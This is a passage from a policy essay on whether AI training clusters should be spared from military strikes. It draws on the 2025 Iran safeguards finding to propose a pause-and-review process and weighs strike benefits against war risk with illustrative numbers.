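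Iran's nuclear programme is the closest thing to a test of this idea. In June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The attack would not have violated a rule that ended protection automatically after any breach.

That would have been a bad rule. A state can break its obligations without posing an immediate danger, and Iran's breach was a failure to explain uranium traces. Iran also had no time to respond to the finding before the bombing started.

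The attacks then damaged the inspections that any conditional rule would depend on. If governments come to believe that finding a country in breach leads to bombing, some will vote against such findings even when the evidence supports them. Inspectors may also soften their reports, or lose access before they can write them.

Iran is an imperfect test, since Israel had never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty or promised to spare inspected sites. Israel might have attacked without the finding. But a rule for AI facilities would have to survive governments that behave in the same way, so it should separate the discovery of a breach from the loss of protection. The steps could be:

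1. Inspectors report a suspected breach at a particular site.
2. The owner stops the disputed training while inspectors watch.
3. The owner has a fixed period to explain or correct the problem.
4. A separate body decides whether the breach is serious enough to end protection for that site only.

The pause matters most, because a government that fears a disaster within weeks will not wait months for a decision. A pause is also easier to arrange for AI than for nuclear material. Iran's enriched uranium remained usable after the centrifuges stopped, but a half-trained model stops improving once its chips stop running. A pause would cost the developer money but destroy nothing, and the work could resume if the suspicion proved false. A refusal to pause would give other governments a better reason for alarm than a disputed report would, though it would not prove bad intent.

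These steps would still fail if the owner had a hidden cluster. Choosing the members of the deciding body would also be hard. If the United States and China could each veto its decisions, neither would ever lose protection, but without a veto both might refuse to join. They might accept a body that could order only a pause and trade penalties. That agreement would be weaker than some supporters of a ban want, but it would probably achieve more than a threat of bombing that nobody believed.

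### Danger, visibility and the risk of war

Whether a strike would reduce the total danger depends on how dangerous the project is, how well outsiders can see it, and how likely the strike is to succeed without starting a war.

Suppose a government thinks that a rival's AI project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. Suppose also that a strike would have a 50 percent chance of preventing it. The strike would remove 5 percentage points of risk, so it would make the world safer only if it had less than a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the people the strike itself would kill.

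Now suppose outsiders cannot see the project clearly, and only one in five projects that look like this one is that dangerous, while the rest are harmless. The expected benefit of the strike falls to 1 percentage point, so even a 2 percent chance of nuclear war would be too high. The benefit is smaller still if the rival can rebuild and try again.

Much of the disagreement about protecting AI facilities comes from different estimates of how dangerous advanced AI would be. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so he would accept a much higher risk of war to stop it. Someone who expects AGI to arrive gradually and bring limited power would rarely accept that risk. They could agree about the history of the nuclear norm and still disagree about whether AI needs a similar one.

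If governments could see more of each other's AI projects, a potential attacker could identify a dangerous one with more confidence. But a conditional agreement would also be easier to enforce, so there would be less need to attack. Governments that have not decided how dangerous superintelligence is could therefore start by learning more about each other's projects, and a promise not to bomb inspected sites would make that easier.

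The chance that a strike would succeed without starting a war varies most from country to country. A strike on a small state's only cluster might succeed without nuclear retaliation, though the attacks on Iran show that inspectors could still lose access. A strike by the United States or China on the other would carry a grave risk of war and might only delay a project spread across many sites. Because so little is reliably known about what either country's most advanced AI systems can do, the case for putting their training clusters off limits looks stronger than the case for keeping the threat of attack. The case for sparing the clusters would weaken if inspectors had good evidence that a project was about to produce an uncontrollable system and its government refused to pause it.
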